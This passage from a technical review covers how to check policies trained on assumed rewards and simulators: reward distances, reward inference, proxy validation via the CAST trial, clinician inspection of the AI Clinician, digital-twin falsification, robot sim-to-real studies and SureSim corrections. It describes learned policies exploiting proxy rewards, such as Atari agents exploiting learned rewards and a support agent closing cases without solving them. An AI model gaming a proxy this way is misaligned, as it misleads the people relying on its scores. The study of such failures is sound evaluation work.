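| Robot arm, direct scores | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Robot arm, comparisons | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

For the robot arm, EPIC gave the much worse reward a slightly smaller distance from the true reward, while DARD ordered the rewards correctly in both tasks. But the size of a DARD distance did not reliably indicate how far the return would fall. The return fell by 10% in the ball game when the distance nearly quadrupled, and by 60% for the robot arm when the distance rose by little more than a quarter. A developer therefore could not choose a safe threshold in one task and apply it in another. DARD also becomes sensitive to noise when all the moves available from a state earn nearly the same reward, as they can when a robot acts in very short time steps.

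The assumed reward can also contain a dangerous error even when the distance is small. In the earlier example, the assumed reward was right in 99 of every 100 recorded situations, but a policy that sought out the remaining situation earned 1 per step in simulation and 0 in reality. If all the rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no shaping to remove, the correlation between the assumed and real rewards is about 0.98 and the distance is only 0.10.

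In 2023, Skalse and colleagues proposed another family of distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC). These distances remove every difference between two rewards that cannot affect how policies rank in a given environment, put the rewards on a common scale, and measure the remaining difference. The resulting distance gives an upper limit on how much a policy could lose by following one reward when the other is correct. Calculating it requires the environment's transition probabilities, so if a developer takes these from a faulty simulator, the limit holds for the simulated environment but not necessarily for the real one.

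In all these experiments and proofs, one of the two rewards is the standard against which the other is judged. Wulfe's team could say which learned reward was better because they had written the true one. A hospital has no true reward to compare against. If two doctors' reward formulas were 0.05 apart, the hospital would know that the doctors agreed, but both formulas could still omit bleeding. Distances are more useful for planning a sweep, since they show whether ten candidate rewards differ in substance or are essentially the same.

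### A distribution of inferred rewards

A sweep treats every reward in the range alike, even when there is evidence that some are more likely to be right. Daniel Brown and colleagues published a method in 2020 that uses people's comparisons of recorded behaviour to calculate how probable each possible reward is. The developer then samples many rewards according to these probabilities, computes the policy's value under each, and reports a low percentile as well as the average.

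In the heparin example, suppose that doctors' comparisons leave a 50% probability that k is 1, 30% that it is 1.5 and 20% that it is 3. The policy's advantage is then +2, +1 or −2 respectively, which averages +0.9 with a 20% chance of a loss. The hospital could reject the policy, or reduce the uncertainty about k by asking the doctors for more comparisons between patients who bled and patients who had clots.

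Brown's team tested the method on Atari games and used the low percentiles to detect policies that seemed to exploit the learned reward. Such a policy often does well on average but badly under some of the rewards that fit the comparisons, because the comparisons included nothing like its behaviour.

The distribution covers only the rewards that the developer's formula can express. If the formula has terms for clots and bleeds but none for length of stay, every reward in the sample will ignore length of stay. More comparisons would also narrow the distribution around any mistake that the doctors share. The low percentile would then rise towards the average without the policy becoming any safer.

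### Whether the proxy has worked before

None of these checks shows that improving a proxy improves the real outcome. To show that, the developer needs past experiments that changed the proxy and also measured the outcome.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning about assumed rewards. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and many assumed that drugs that suppressed those beats would save lives. The trial took patients whose irregular beats had responded to a drug and randomly assigned them to continue it or take a placebo. In the results published in 1991 for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients on a drug died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

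A policy trained to reduce irregular heartbeats would have recommended these drugs, and every estimate that used the same reward would have favoured it. Irregular beats did correlate with death, but the correlation came from differences between patients. Choosing a treatment requires knowing what would happen to a given patient when a drug changed the number of irregular beats. The drugs could also cause fatal disturbances that the proxy did not measure.

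To check a proxy, the developer lists earlier randomised experiments and records how much each one changed the proxy and the real outcome. If the proxy is good, experiments that raised it more should also have improved the outcome more. The support company might have a dozen past changes to its agent, each with closing rates and a later survey of whether the problem was solved. The proxy fails if several changes raised the closing rate but did not raise the share of solved problems.

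Chance can make a proxy look better than it is. If one group in an experiment happened to have easier cases, the agent would close and solve more of them, and the two measures would rise together even if the tested change had no effect. The company can avoid this by randomly splitting the customers in each experiment into two halves, then estimating the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other.

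Most organisations also have few experiments. If the proxy and the outcome moved in the same direction in each of eight past experiments, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes the new policy resembles the earlier changes. People probably made those changes to improve the service, whereas a learning program searches directly for a higher closing rate and may find ways to raise it that nobody has tried.

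In medicine, there may be no past experiments. Before CAST, no large trial had tested whether suppressing these heartbeats reduced deaths. A hospital in that position cannot run the check and should treat the link between its proxy and survival as an assumption.

### Reading simulated patients' charts

A developer can ask doctors to read a simulator's predictions. In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), Ji, Oberst and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician sepsis policy from its public code, using 20,090 intensive-care admissions. Doctors could not read thousands of simulated stays, so the team selected the two kinds of case most likely to reveal a fault: those where the policy recommended an aggressive treatment that doctors almost never gave to patients in the same state, and those where the model predicted a far better outcome than the patient had. For each selected patient, they generated five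 simulated courses under the learned policy and compared them with the real course and the medical notes.

One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors most often gave patients in her state no vasopressor and 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep a drip open. The policy recommended a vasopressor and 848 millilitres of fluid, although she had fluid on her lungs and no clear need for blood pressure support. In two of the five simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor. Doctors would normally wean a patient off the drug and monitor her before discharging her from intensive care.

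The second patient had collapsed because of a large lung tumour and died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. The state did not include the tumour, and in all five simulations he survived for at least 90 days on adjusted doses of fluid and vasopressor, neither of which treats cancer.

Two odd cases could be accidents, so Ji and colleagues looked for their causes in the whole data set. The early discharges came largely from how the original study prepared its records. It cut each stay off after 20 steps and attached the patient's 90-day outcome to the last step. The fitted model therefore treated patients still in intensive care at that point as if they had just left, and overestimated the chance of leaving at every earlier step. Of the stays that ended with discharge and survival, 4.9% of the real ones and 52.8% of the simulated ones ended with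 the patient on a vasopressor.

When the AI Clinician team tested its model, the average length of the simulated stays almost exactly matched that of the real ones. Ji's team simulated stays under the doctors' own policy and compared the full range of lengths. The real lengths clustered around a typical value, apart from the many stays cut off at the limit, while short stays were the most common in the simulation and longer ones were steadily rarer. As Ji's team points out, a comparison of averages can miss such a difference, so the AI Clinician team's test deserves less weight.

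The aggressive doses had a simpler cause. In the bypass patient's state, only six patients in the training data had received the recommended treatment, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 survived. The model therefore learned that the rare treatment was better. But if both treatments had the same 92% survival rate, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time. The pattern was common. In the 100 states where doctors most rarely chose the policy's treatment, the data contained an average of 6.4 examples of it, compared with 154.5 of the doctors' usual choice. The usual choice included no vasopressor in 99 of those 100 states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of them.

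Trajectory inspection requires a simulator that produces whole courses of treatment, access to the notes, and a doctor willing to read them. It can reveal faults nobody thought to test for. However, doctors read only a few cases and can recognise only predictions that look wrong. A simulator that slightly exaggerated a drug's benefit for every patient would produce believable charts. Doctors may also reject a correct prediction if the policy works in a way that contradicts their experience.

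### Proving a simulator wrong

In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) offer a statistical test that does not depend on anyone's judgement of what looks plausible. A digital twin is a simulator meant to predict how a real process, such as a patient's illness, will respond to different actions. They explain that ordinary records can prove a twin wrong without assuming that nothing unrecorded influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Proving it correct would require that assumption, however many records there are.

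The argument builds on bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Take a group of patients of whom a share p received a certain treatment, and let ȳ be their average result. Nobody knows how the others would have responded, but if results must lie between a lowest value and a highest value, the average for the whole group under that treatment must lie between

$$p\,\bar y + (1-p)\,y_{\text{low}} \quad\text{and}\quad p\,\bar y + (1-p)\,y_{\text{high}}$$

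Suppose 80% of a group received a treatment and their glucose averaged 150 mg/dL, on a scale limited to 110–190. If everyone in the group had been treated, the average would have been between 142 and 158. A twin's prediction of 165 would therefore be wrong, whatever hidden reasons doctors had for their choices. If only 27.3% of the group had received the treatment, which is how often GLUCOSE and the clinicians agreed, the range would be 121 to 179 and the same prediction would pass. The test is therefore strongest for treatments doctors already give and weakest for those a new policy would introduce.

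Manski's bounds are too wide for long sequences of treatment, because few patients receive exactly the same sequence. Cornish and colleagues narrow them by also selecting patients on what happened during treatment, such as a fall in blood pressure in the second hour. This condition applies to each patient only until their treatment departs from the sequence under study. Patients whose treatment departs stay in the group, and the calculation gives them the lowest or highest possible result, as before. Doctors more often give the same treatment to patients with similar courses, so p is larger.

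They applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source model of the human body, using the first four hours of 11,677 intensive-care stays for sepsis. They used a random 5% of the stays to choose 1,442 hypotheses about 14 measurements, and the rest to test them. After they corrected for the large number of tests, at least one hypothesis failed for ten of the measurements. Blood chloride failed 24 of 94 tests, sodium 21 of 94 and potassium 13 of 94. With Manski's original bounds, chloride failed only one test and potassium none.

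Pulse consistently predicted chloride and skin temperature too low, and sodium and glucose too high, which is useful for a developer to know. For example, an insulin policy tested in a simulator that predicts glucose too high would probably seem less likely to cause dangerously low glucose than it is.

Cornish's team also shows why just plotting simulated results against recorded ones can mislead. For bicarbonate, another blood measurement, the simulated and recorded averages were closer in the second of two patient groups, yet the test proved the twin wrong only in that group. The recorded average covers only the patients whose doctors chose that treatment, while the twin predicts results for everyone in the group, so the two averages may differ even if the twin is correct.

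A twin that passes may still be badly wrong, especially where p is small. The case study also limited each measurement to the range between its 20th and 80th percentiles. This narrowed the bounds, but a twin that turned a moderately high potassium level into a fatal one would score the same as a correct twin. The result applies only to patients like those in the records.

### Predicting results that are already known

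If an organisation has changed its policy before, it can test whether the simulator would have predicted the result. The developer fits the simulator to records from before the change, writes down its predictions for the policy that followed, and only then compares them with what happened. This is a harder test than reproducing the data the simulator was fitted to, and it covers actions that the earlier policy seldom took.

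It matters which figures the developer compares, as the lengths of stay in the sepsis model showed. In *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Frujeri and colleagues (2022) warn that matching a summary figure is necessary for an accurate simulation but not sufficient. The developer should therefore compare several figures, including how results vary between groups and how often rare harms occur, and should choose them before seeing the results of the comparison.

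Tang and colleagues studied programs that continue to learn after release, which are harder to simulate because their policy keeps changing. Their simulator replays recorded events instead of generating new ones with a fitted model, and it stops when it has no suitable record left. In a small navigation task, it typically ran for 16 rounds of training and followed the real learning curve closely. Cruder versions ran for all 50 rounds, but their error was more than five times as large. Stopping early at least shows where the evidence ends, whereas a fitted model produces a result for any policy.

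A successful prediction supports using the simulator for similar changes. But a simulator that correctly predicted the effect of doctors moving from one moderate dose to another could still fail at a dose nobody had used.

### Several policies in several simulators

Early work on teaching programs showed that simulated gains can far exceed real ones. A tutoring program chooses which exercise a pupil sees next. Developers fit a model of learning to past pupils' answers, search for the order of exercises that teaches the simulated pupils most, and then often use the same model to estimate the gain. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) gives an example from a program that teaches fractions. Simulated pupils learned more under the new policy than under the old one, but real pupils did not.

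The paper's remedy is to test every policy in several models of the pupil, including some that were not used to design the policy. The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each policy. This method requires more than one credible model of learning, each fitted to the same records.

An invented example shows how this exposes a fault. A pupil has 20 exercises in which to learn ten facts, and each exercise on an unknown fact has a 50% chance of teaching it. The old policy goes through all ten facts twice. The new policy repeats each fact until the pupil knows it, then never returns to it. In the first simulator, pupils never forget. In the second, a pupil who has learned a fact has a 90% chance of remembering it until the final test if they practised it again in a later round, and a 40% chance if they did not.

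| Facts known at the final test | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator without forgetting | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| Simulator with forgetting | 5.5 | 3.6 |

A developer who designed and tested the new policy in the first simulator would expect a gain of 1.6 facts. The second row shows that the gain depends on pupils not forgetting. Neither row proves which simulator is right, but the developer now knows to check whether pupils forget, and could do so using records of pupils who took a delayed test.

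A policy fails when its advantage disappears or reverses in a model that fits the records about as well as the others. A policy that keeps its advantage in every model is a better candidate for a real experiment. The *Robust Evaluation Matrix* also includes an example of this, from an earlier study of how people learn concepts. Both examples came from teaching experiments that had already taken place, so they show that the matrix can account for known results, which is easier than predicting new ones.

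Adding rows helps only if the models differ in ways that matter. Three models that all leave out forgetting, or all leave out boredom, would agree with one another. A reference column for random ordering can reveal a simulator in which every policy does well. All the rows share one reward, here the number of facts known at the final test, so a developer who cares about understanding has to check separately whether the test measures it.

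Predicted gains sometimes appear in real trials. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues chose policies for an educational game by estimating their value from past players' records, using a method designed to avoid depending on any one model of the pupil. They then tested the best candidates on 2,000 students. The learned policy raised the reward by 32% and did significantly better than both a random order and one designed by experts. The reward was based on achievement in the game, so the experiment confirms the estimate of game performance but doesn't show how much more the students learned.

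## Comparing simulated scores with real trials and correcting them

A developer who can run even a few real trials can measure how wrong the simulated scores are and correct them. Most of the evidence comes from robotics, where a failed attempt usually does little harm, researchers can repeat the same task many times, and anyone can see whether the robot completed it.

### Three measures of agreement

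Suppose a team has tested K policies both in simulation and in reality. Policy i succeeds at rate S_i in simulation and R_i in reality, and S̄ and R̄ are the averages over all the policies. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, whatever its slope or height, and about 0 when the scores are unrelated.

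*Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if simulation and reality rank two policies differently, and 0 otherwise. Each mistake counts in proportion to the real difference between the two policies, so swapping policies that succeed 50% and 52% of the time adds very little. The formula takes the worst mistake involving each policy and averages them. An MMRV of 0 means the ranking contains no mistakes.

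The *absolute bias* is the average absolute gap between a policy's simulated and real scores, |S_i − R_i|. An invented example with three policies and two simulators shows how the measures can disagree.

| | Reality | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Policy 2 | 50% | 80% | 62% |
| Policy 3 | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.13 |
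| Absolute bias | | 30 points | 7 points |

Simulator A ranks the three policies correctly but overstates their success rates by 20 to 40 points. A team could use it to choose the best policy, but if the team released every policy that scored at least 75% in simulation, two of them would score below 75% in real trials. Simulator B's scores are much more accurate, but a team using it would choose policy 2 over policy 3, whose real success rate is 20 points higher.

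The correlation also depends on which policies the team includes. Suppose a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and are unrelated to how good the policies are. The correlation will be about 0.98 if the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, but about 0.71 if that standard deviation is only 5 points, although the simulator is no worse. A team can therefore easily raise the correlation by adding a few half-trained policies. Developers usually have to choose between policies of similar quality, and the correlation is lower among those.

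### What the robot experiments found

One way to avoid both simulation and real trials is to compare a policy's movements with those in recorded demonstrations. Xuanlin Li, Kyle Hsu and colleagues compared this method with simulation in 2024, using SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. They matched the simulated camera images to real ones and tuned the simulated arm to move like the real arm. A policy's success in this simulation had a correlation of 0.924 with its real success, while its error on the recorded movements had a correlation of only 0.308. Simulation shows the outcome of a policy's movements, which the error doesn't measure. A policy can copy the demonstrations closely and still miss a handle by a centimetre, or it can pick up the object in a way that nobody demonstrated.

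The correlation was lower in a later test. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators on nine tabletop tasks, using five vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers changed the appearance of the scene, the positions of objects, the wording of the instruction or the object itself, and compared the policies' simulated and real success under each kind of change. The table shows averages over these changes. SIMPLER's averages leave out new objects because the simulator does not support them.

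| Simulator | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |

SIMPLER's correlation in the newer study was less than half of that in the original study. The two results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different policies, tasks and hardware. They suggest that developers cannot assume a simulator's correlation with one set of policies and tasks will hold for others. Even within the newer study, VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real one exactly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the appearance changed.

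The differences between the simulators are also uncertain. Each real score comes from five attempts at each task, about 45 in all. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points, so some of the real rankings could be wrong. Five policies are very few for estimating a correlation. When object positions changed, REALM's correlation was 0.865, but with five policies the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.99. The paper warns against reading its results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

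Developers may also want to know what makes a policy fail. For each policy, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* scores the least damaging kind of change 0 and the most damaging 1, with the others in between. In real trials, new objects did the most damage, averaging 1.00, followed by new positions at 0.68. The averages in REALM were similar, at 1.00 and 0.64. In VLA-Arena, new objects averaged only 0.30 and new positions 1.00, so a team relying on it would have worked on the wrong weakness, even though its average correlation was close to REALM's.

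A policy may fail in simulation only because the images look unfamiliar, so light training inside the simulator can improve the agreement between simulated and real scores. After such training in REALM, the average rank correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875 and MMRV halved. REALM tested 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations per task and got the best overall agreement with 10. With 20, the simulated pattern of weaknesses matched reality less well than with no training. REALM compared all three amounts with real results, so the best one probably looks somewhat better than it would in a new test.

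### Simulators built from videos of the real scene

Newer simulators often reconstruct a particular workspace. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) turns a short video of a robot's workspace into a nearly photorealistic 3D scene. This scene supplies only the camera images, while a simpler model of the robot, the movable objects and the table handles the physics. The team tested three policies on two tasks, putting a block into a bowl and two pieces of fruit on a plate.

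In both tasks, the simulator ranked the three policies correctly, so MMRV was 0, and the correlations between simulated and real success were 0.98 and 0.99. But simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success, except for one policy on the fruit task, where the two were equal. A team that applied a strict release standard to the simulated scores could therefore reject a policy that was good enough in real trials.

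As in the YouTube Music study, a correct ranking of only three policies is weak evidence. Even if the scores were unrelated, a correlation of 0.98 or more would occur about 6% of the time. Sato's team also included one of the policies specifically to widen the range of performance, which tends to raise the correlation. The second task adds less evidence than it seems to because it tested the same policies. Each real success rate comes from 15 attempts, so a gap of 7 to 14 points amounts to about one or two attempts. All five gaps were in the same direction, however, which makes it more likely that the simulator underestimated real success rates.

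*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) covers more tasks, with reconstructed scenes for seven, some of which required two arms or several steps. The team tested five ready-made policies on the four easier tasks and three specially trained policies on the three harder ones. The average correlation was 0.911 and the average MMRV was 0.018. PolaRiS, an earlier reconstruction method, had an average correlation more than 0.59 lower in the same tests. However, PolaRiS does better when developers first train the policies briefly on its simulated data, a step the team deliberately left out for both methods.

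The same paper shows that simulated scores can exaggerate a policy's improvement when developers train the policy in the simulator they use to test it. One ready-made policy succeeded in 30% of simulated attempts and 28% of real ones on a set of 13 tasks. After training on simulated demonstrations of those tasks, it succeeded in 61% of simulated attempts and 46% of real ones. The training helped in both settings, but the gap between the two scores grew from 2 points to 15. A second policy with the same kind of training scored 51% in simulation and 45% in reality, so the first policy's lead was 10 points in simulation but only 1 point on the robot.

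Other simulators use no physics code. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the next camera image from recent images and the robot's actions. The policy chooses an action based on the predicted image, and the model then predicts the next one. For each task, the model learned from about 600 recordings of a person moving the robot around, which took one person about six hours to collect.

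Wang's team compared four types of policy, including partly trained versions, on four tasks, using the same 20 starting positions in the model and in reality. They report strong positive correlations for all four tasks, though the model's scores tended to be slightly too high on three. The partly trained versions widened the spread of performance, and the starting positions came from the range the model had seen in training. The results therefore support using the model to discard clearly inferior policies in familiar situations, but provide less evidence about choosing between policies that perform similarly or about unfamiliar positions.

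### Agreement on the wrong test

Comparisons like these usually apply the same success test in simulation and in the real trials, so they measure error from the simulator but not from the reward. If the test is wrong, the simulated and real scores can match perfectly and both be wrong.

Sato's team used the same success criteria in simulation and on the robot. A language model selects the criteria from a fixed list of checks that programmers wrote. One check, for whether an object is on another, requires the two to line up horizontally and the upper one to be at the right height. A robot that bruised the banana while placing it on the plate would pass in both settings, and the correlation would stay at 0.99.

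In the world-model study, the score for pushing a T-shaped block onto a target is the greatest overlap between the block and the target during the attempt. A policy that lines up the block and then knocks it away therefore scores as well as one that leaves it in place. Wang and colleagues used the same score for the model and the robot, so even perfect agreement between the two would not reveal this problem.

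The problem is harder to notice when the outcome is harder to observe than a block's position. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a robot told to wash a cup. It can make all the right movements without getting the cup clean, so cleanliness needs a separate test. If the simulated and real trials both counted completed movements as success, they might both have a success rate of 90% while many cups were still dirty.

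Using different judges for the simulated and real trials helps somewhat. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) simulated soft objects such as rope and a plush toy. A program calculated success in simulation, people judged it in the real trials, and the team reports a strong correlation between the two. This is some evidence that the program's calculation matches what people see. But the people applied the same definition of success as the program, for example that no part of the toy sticks out of the box, so the comparison does not test whether that definition is right.

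### Adding the average difference

Paired trials can also correct a simulated score. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many easily obtained predictions with a few trustworthy measurements. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied it to robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). Their method, SureSim, uses simulated scores as the predictions and scores from real trials as the measurements.

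The team runs the policy on N cases in simulation only and on n further cases in both simulation and reality. If f is a case's simulated score and Y its real score, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j - f_j\right)$$

The first term is the average simulated score. The second, called the *rectifier*, is the average difference between real and simulated scores in the paired trials.

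The support company from the earlier example could use this method for its new agent. The agent's average score over 2,000 simulated cases is 0.85, counting closed cases. The company then lets the agent serve 50 real customers and gives a simulated customer the same 50 requests. A week later, it asks the real customers whether the agent solved the problem, counting a partly solved problem as half. The real average is 0.55, and the simulated average for the same 50 cases is 0.84. The corrected estimate is

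$$0.85 + (0.55 - 0.84) = 0.56$$

The 2,000 simulated cases raise the estimate slightly above the 0.55 from the real trials because the 50 cases were slightly harder than average for the simulated agent.

The company has to choose the 50 cases at random from the same population as the 2,000. If it tried the agent only on simple requests, where the simulated and real scores might differ by just 0.10, the corrected estimate would be 0.75.

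A correction also applies only to the policy it was measured on. The company's old agent closed 70% of simulated cases and solved 65% of real ones, a difference of 5 points. If the company applied that correction to the new agent, it would expect that agent to solve 80% of cases. The new agent needs a much larger correction because it closes many more cases without solving them.

### When simulation adds information

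The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator can make it less precise than the real trials alone. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}$$

while the variance of a plain average of the real trials is Var(Y)/n. With thousands of simulated cases, the term with N is negligible, so the correction helps only if the differences Y − f vary less than the real scores do. Since

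$$\mathrm{Var}(Y-f) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Var}(f) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)$$

this requires the covariance of the real and simulated scores to be more than half of Var(f).

To see how demanding this is, suppose that every score is either 0 or 1, with a success rate of 0.56 in reality and 0.85 in simulation. The variance of the simulated scores is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, so the covariance must be more than half of this, or about 0.064. The covariance is the share of cases that succeed in both settings minus the share expected if the scores were unrelated, which is 0.56 × 0.85 = 0.476. At most 0.56 of cases can succeed in both settings, so the covariance cannot be more than 0.084.

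Simulation therefore helps only in a narrow range. An uninformative simulator would predict success in 85% of the cases that really succeed, because it predicts success in 85% of all cases. The correction is worthwhile only if the simulator predicts success in more than 96% of the cases that really succeed. The next table shows what 50 paired trials and 2,000 simulated cases are worth at different levels of covariance.

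| Covariance | 95% margin of error | Equivalent number of real trials alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (simulation uninformative) | ±17 points | 33 |
| 0.064 (break-even) | ±14 points | about 50 |
| 0.084 (highest possible) | ±13 points | 59 |

Even at the highest possible covariance, the company would save only 9 of 59 real trials. In at least 29% of all cases, the simulator reports success but the agent fails in reality. These errors vary from case to case, so the paired trials have to average them out.

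A later version of the method, PPI++, reduces the risk of making the estimate worse. It multiplies the simulated scores by a weight, which is lower when those scores predict the real ones badly. If the simulator is uninformative, the weight is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the plain average of the real trials. With the highest possible covariance in this example, the best weight would be 0.66, and the 50 paired trials would give an estimate about as precise as 64 real trials alone. The company would have to estimate the weight from the trials, which can reduce precision when there are few of them.

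The robot studies above measured how simulated and real scores correlate across policies, but here we need the correlation across individual cases under one policy. A simulator can rank policies well because some are better at everything, and still be unable to predict which attempts a given policy will fail. Repeating a real attempt can also give a different result, and no simulator can predict that variation.

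### How many real trials SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a digital model of each object from a single photograph and added up to 2,100 more objects from digital libraries. Real attempts could earn partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp. To make the paired scores match more closely, the team used the same random seed in both settings, because one policy's movements depend partly on chance. They also averaged simulated attempts from 20 slightly different positions around each real one.

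The team used 60 paired trials in each test. It then calculated how many real trials alone would have given a confidence interval as narrow as SureSim's.

| Test | Correlation between paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on a tomato, other objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
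| General policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the first test, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Judging by the variances alone, the correction should have saved nearly half of the real trials. SureSim's intervals are guaranteed to be valid for small samples and any distribution of scores between fixed limits, and this guarantee probably reduced the gain. The guarantee is still valuable, because when a second simulator stood in for reality, a competing method without the guarantee produced intervals that contained the true average less often as the team added simulated runs.

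Simulation did not help in the third test because the policy nearly always succeeded. Its average real score was 0.983, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict, and the simulated failures occurred in the wrong cases. The simulated average was 0.932, only about 0.05 too low, so a developer who looked only at the averages might have thought this simulator was good enough to replace some of the real trials.

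Adding simulated runs narrows the interval only up to a point. In the second test, the interval had almost stopped narrowing after 500 additional simulated cases, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired trials. Badithela's team therefore recommends checking that the differences vary less than the real scores before spending much effort on large-scale simulation.

The second test also shows why the extra cases have to come from the same population as the physical objects. The average simulated score was 0.820 for the physical objects but 0.772 for the library objects. The correction therefore puts the policy's average score at about 0.78, although its average real score was 0.825. These figures are averages over 100 random selections of objects, so chance explains little of the difference. The library objects were probably harder to handle in simulation. The interval's guarantee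 assumes that the two groups match, but they did not match exactly, even after the team removed library objects unlike the physical ones.

### What the paired trials must record

When the reward is assumed, the correction is valid only if the real trial in each pair records the real outcome. The difference Y − f then includes both the reward error and the simulator error, so the rectifier removes both from the average.

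Suppose the support company had instead recorded whether the agent closed each of the 50 real cases. The real average might have been 0.79, and the corrected estimate would have been 0.85 + (0.79 − 0.84) = 0.80. This accurately estimates the closing rate, with a valid confidence interval, but the agent solves only about 55% of cases. The company would probably trust the 0.80 more than the original 0.85 because it includes real trials.

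The simulated score does not have to measure the real outcome. The company can keep counting closed cases in simulation, because the rectifier compares them with solved problems. If closing a case is only weakly related to solving the problem, the covariance will be low and the simulated cases will add little or nothing. A bad reward then makes the estimate less precise than a good one would, but no longer biases it. *PERRY*, the method described earlier for adding simulated treatments to hospital records, uses a similar correction but does not remove this bias when the records contain only the assumed reward.

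Paired trials take as long as the real outcome takes to appear. The support company has to wait a week for its survey, and its agent has to serve 50 customers before anyone knows how well it works. For the insulin policy, a hospital would have to treat patients with the recommended doses, start a simulation from each patient's condition after surgery, and follow the patients long enough to record infections, kidney injuries and deaths. If the hospital recorded only glucose, it could correct the simulator's forecasts, but the formula would still give a higher score to a day at 200 mg/dL than to a day at 100.

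## From silent running to a randomised trial

Paired trials can correct a simulated score, but only after somebody has followed the policy. Hospitals and companies can introduce the policy in stages, first recording its advice, then showing that advice to staff, and finally comparing people treated with and without it.

### Recording advice that nobody follows

In *silent running*, also called shadow mode, the policy receives live data and the software records its advice, but staff don't see it. A hospital could run the insulin policy this way for a month, storing a recommended dose every hour while clinicians treat patients as usual.

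Silent running mainly tests the inputs. Old records are tidier than live ones because staff have had time to enter late results and correct mistakes. A policy designed for hourly glucose readings may have only one from three hours ago, and silent running shows how often that happens. It can also reveal missing measurements, wrong units and patients unlike those in the training data. The hospital can check whether GLUCOSE's recommendations match its clinicians' decisions about as often as they did in the test records. A much lower rate would suggest that the patients, the clinicians' habits or the data feed had changed.

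A hospital with a simulator can also test the simulator by using it to forecast each patient's next glucose reading after the dose the clinician gave. This is a fair test because nobody could have fitted the simulator to readings that did not yet exist, but it covers only the doses that clinicians choose.

Silent running cannot show what would have happened if someone had followed the policy's advice. It also tests the policy only one step at a time. If GLUCOSE recommends less insulin than the clinician gives, the patient's next glucose reading reflects the clinician's dose, so the hospital never sees the result of a whole day of smaller doses. A support company has the same problem if its agent drafts replies while an employee answers the customer, because the customer's next message responds to the employee.

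### Defining hazards in advance

Before showing advice to doctors, developers can list the dangerous recommendations they most want to avoid and count how often the policy makes them. This can form part of a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician, which had been claimed to outperform doctors based on past records, in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They defined four hazards from expert opinion and earlier research, then looked for them in 984,269 recorded decision points.

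| Hazard | Decision points at risk | Clinicians took the hazardous action |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid when mean blood pressure is below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 54% |
| The highest vasopressor dose when mean blood pressure is above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid when blood pressure and the pressure in the central veins are both low | 661 | 54% |
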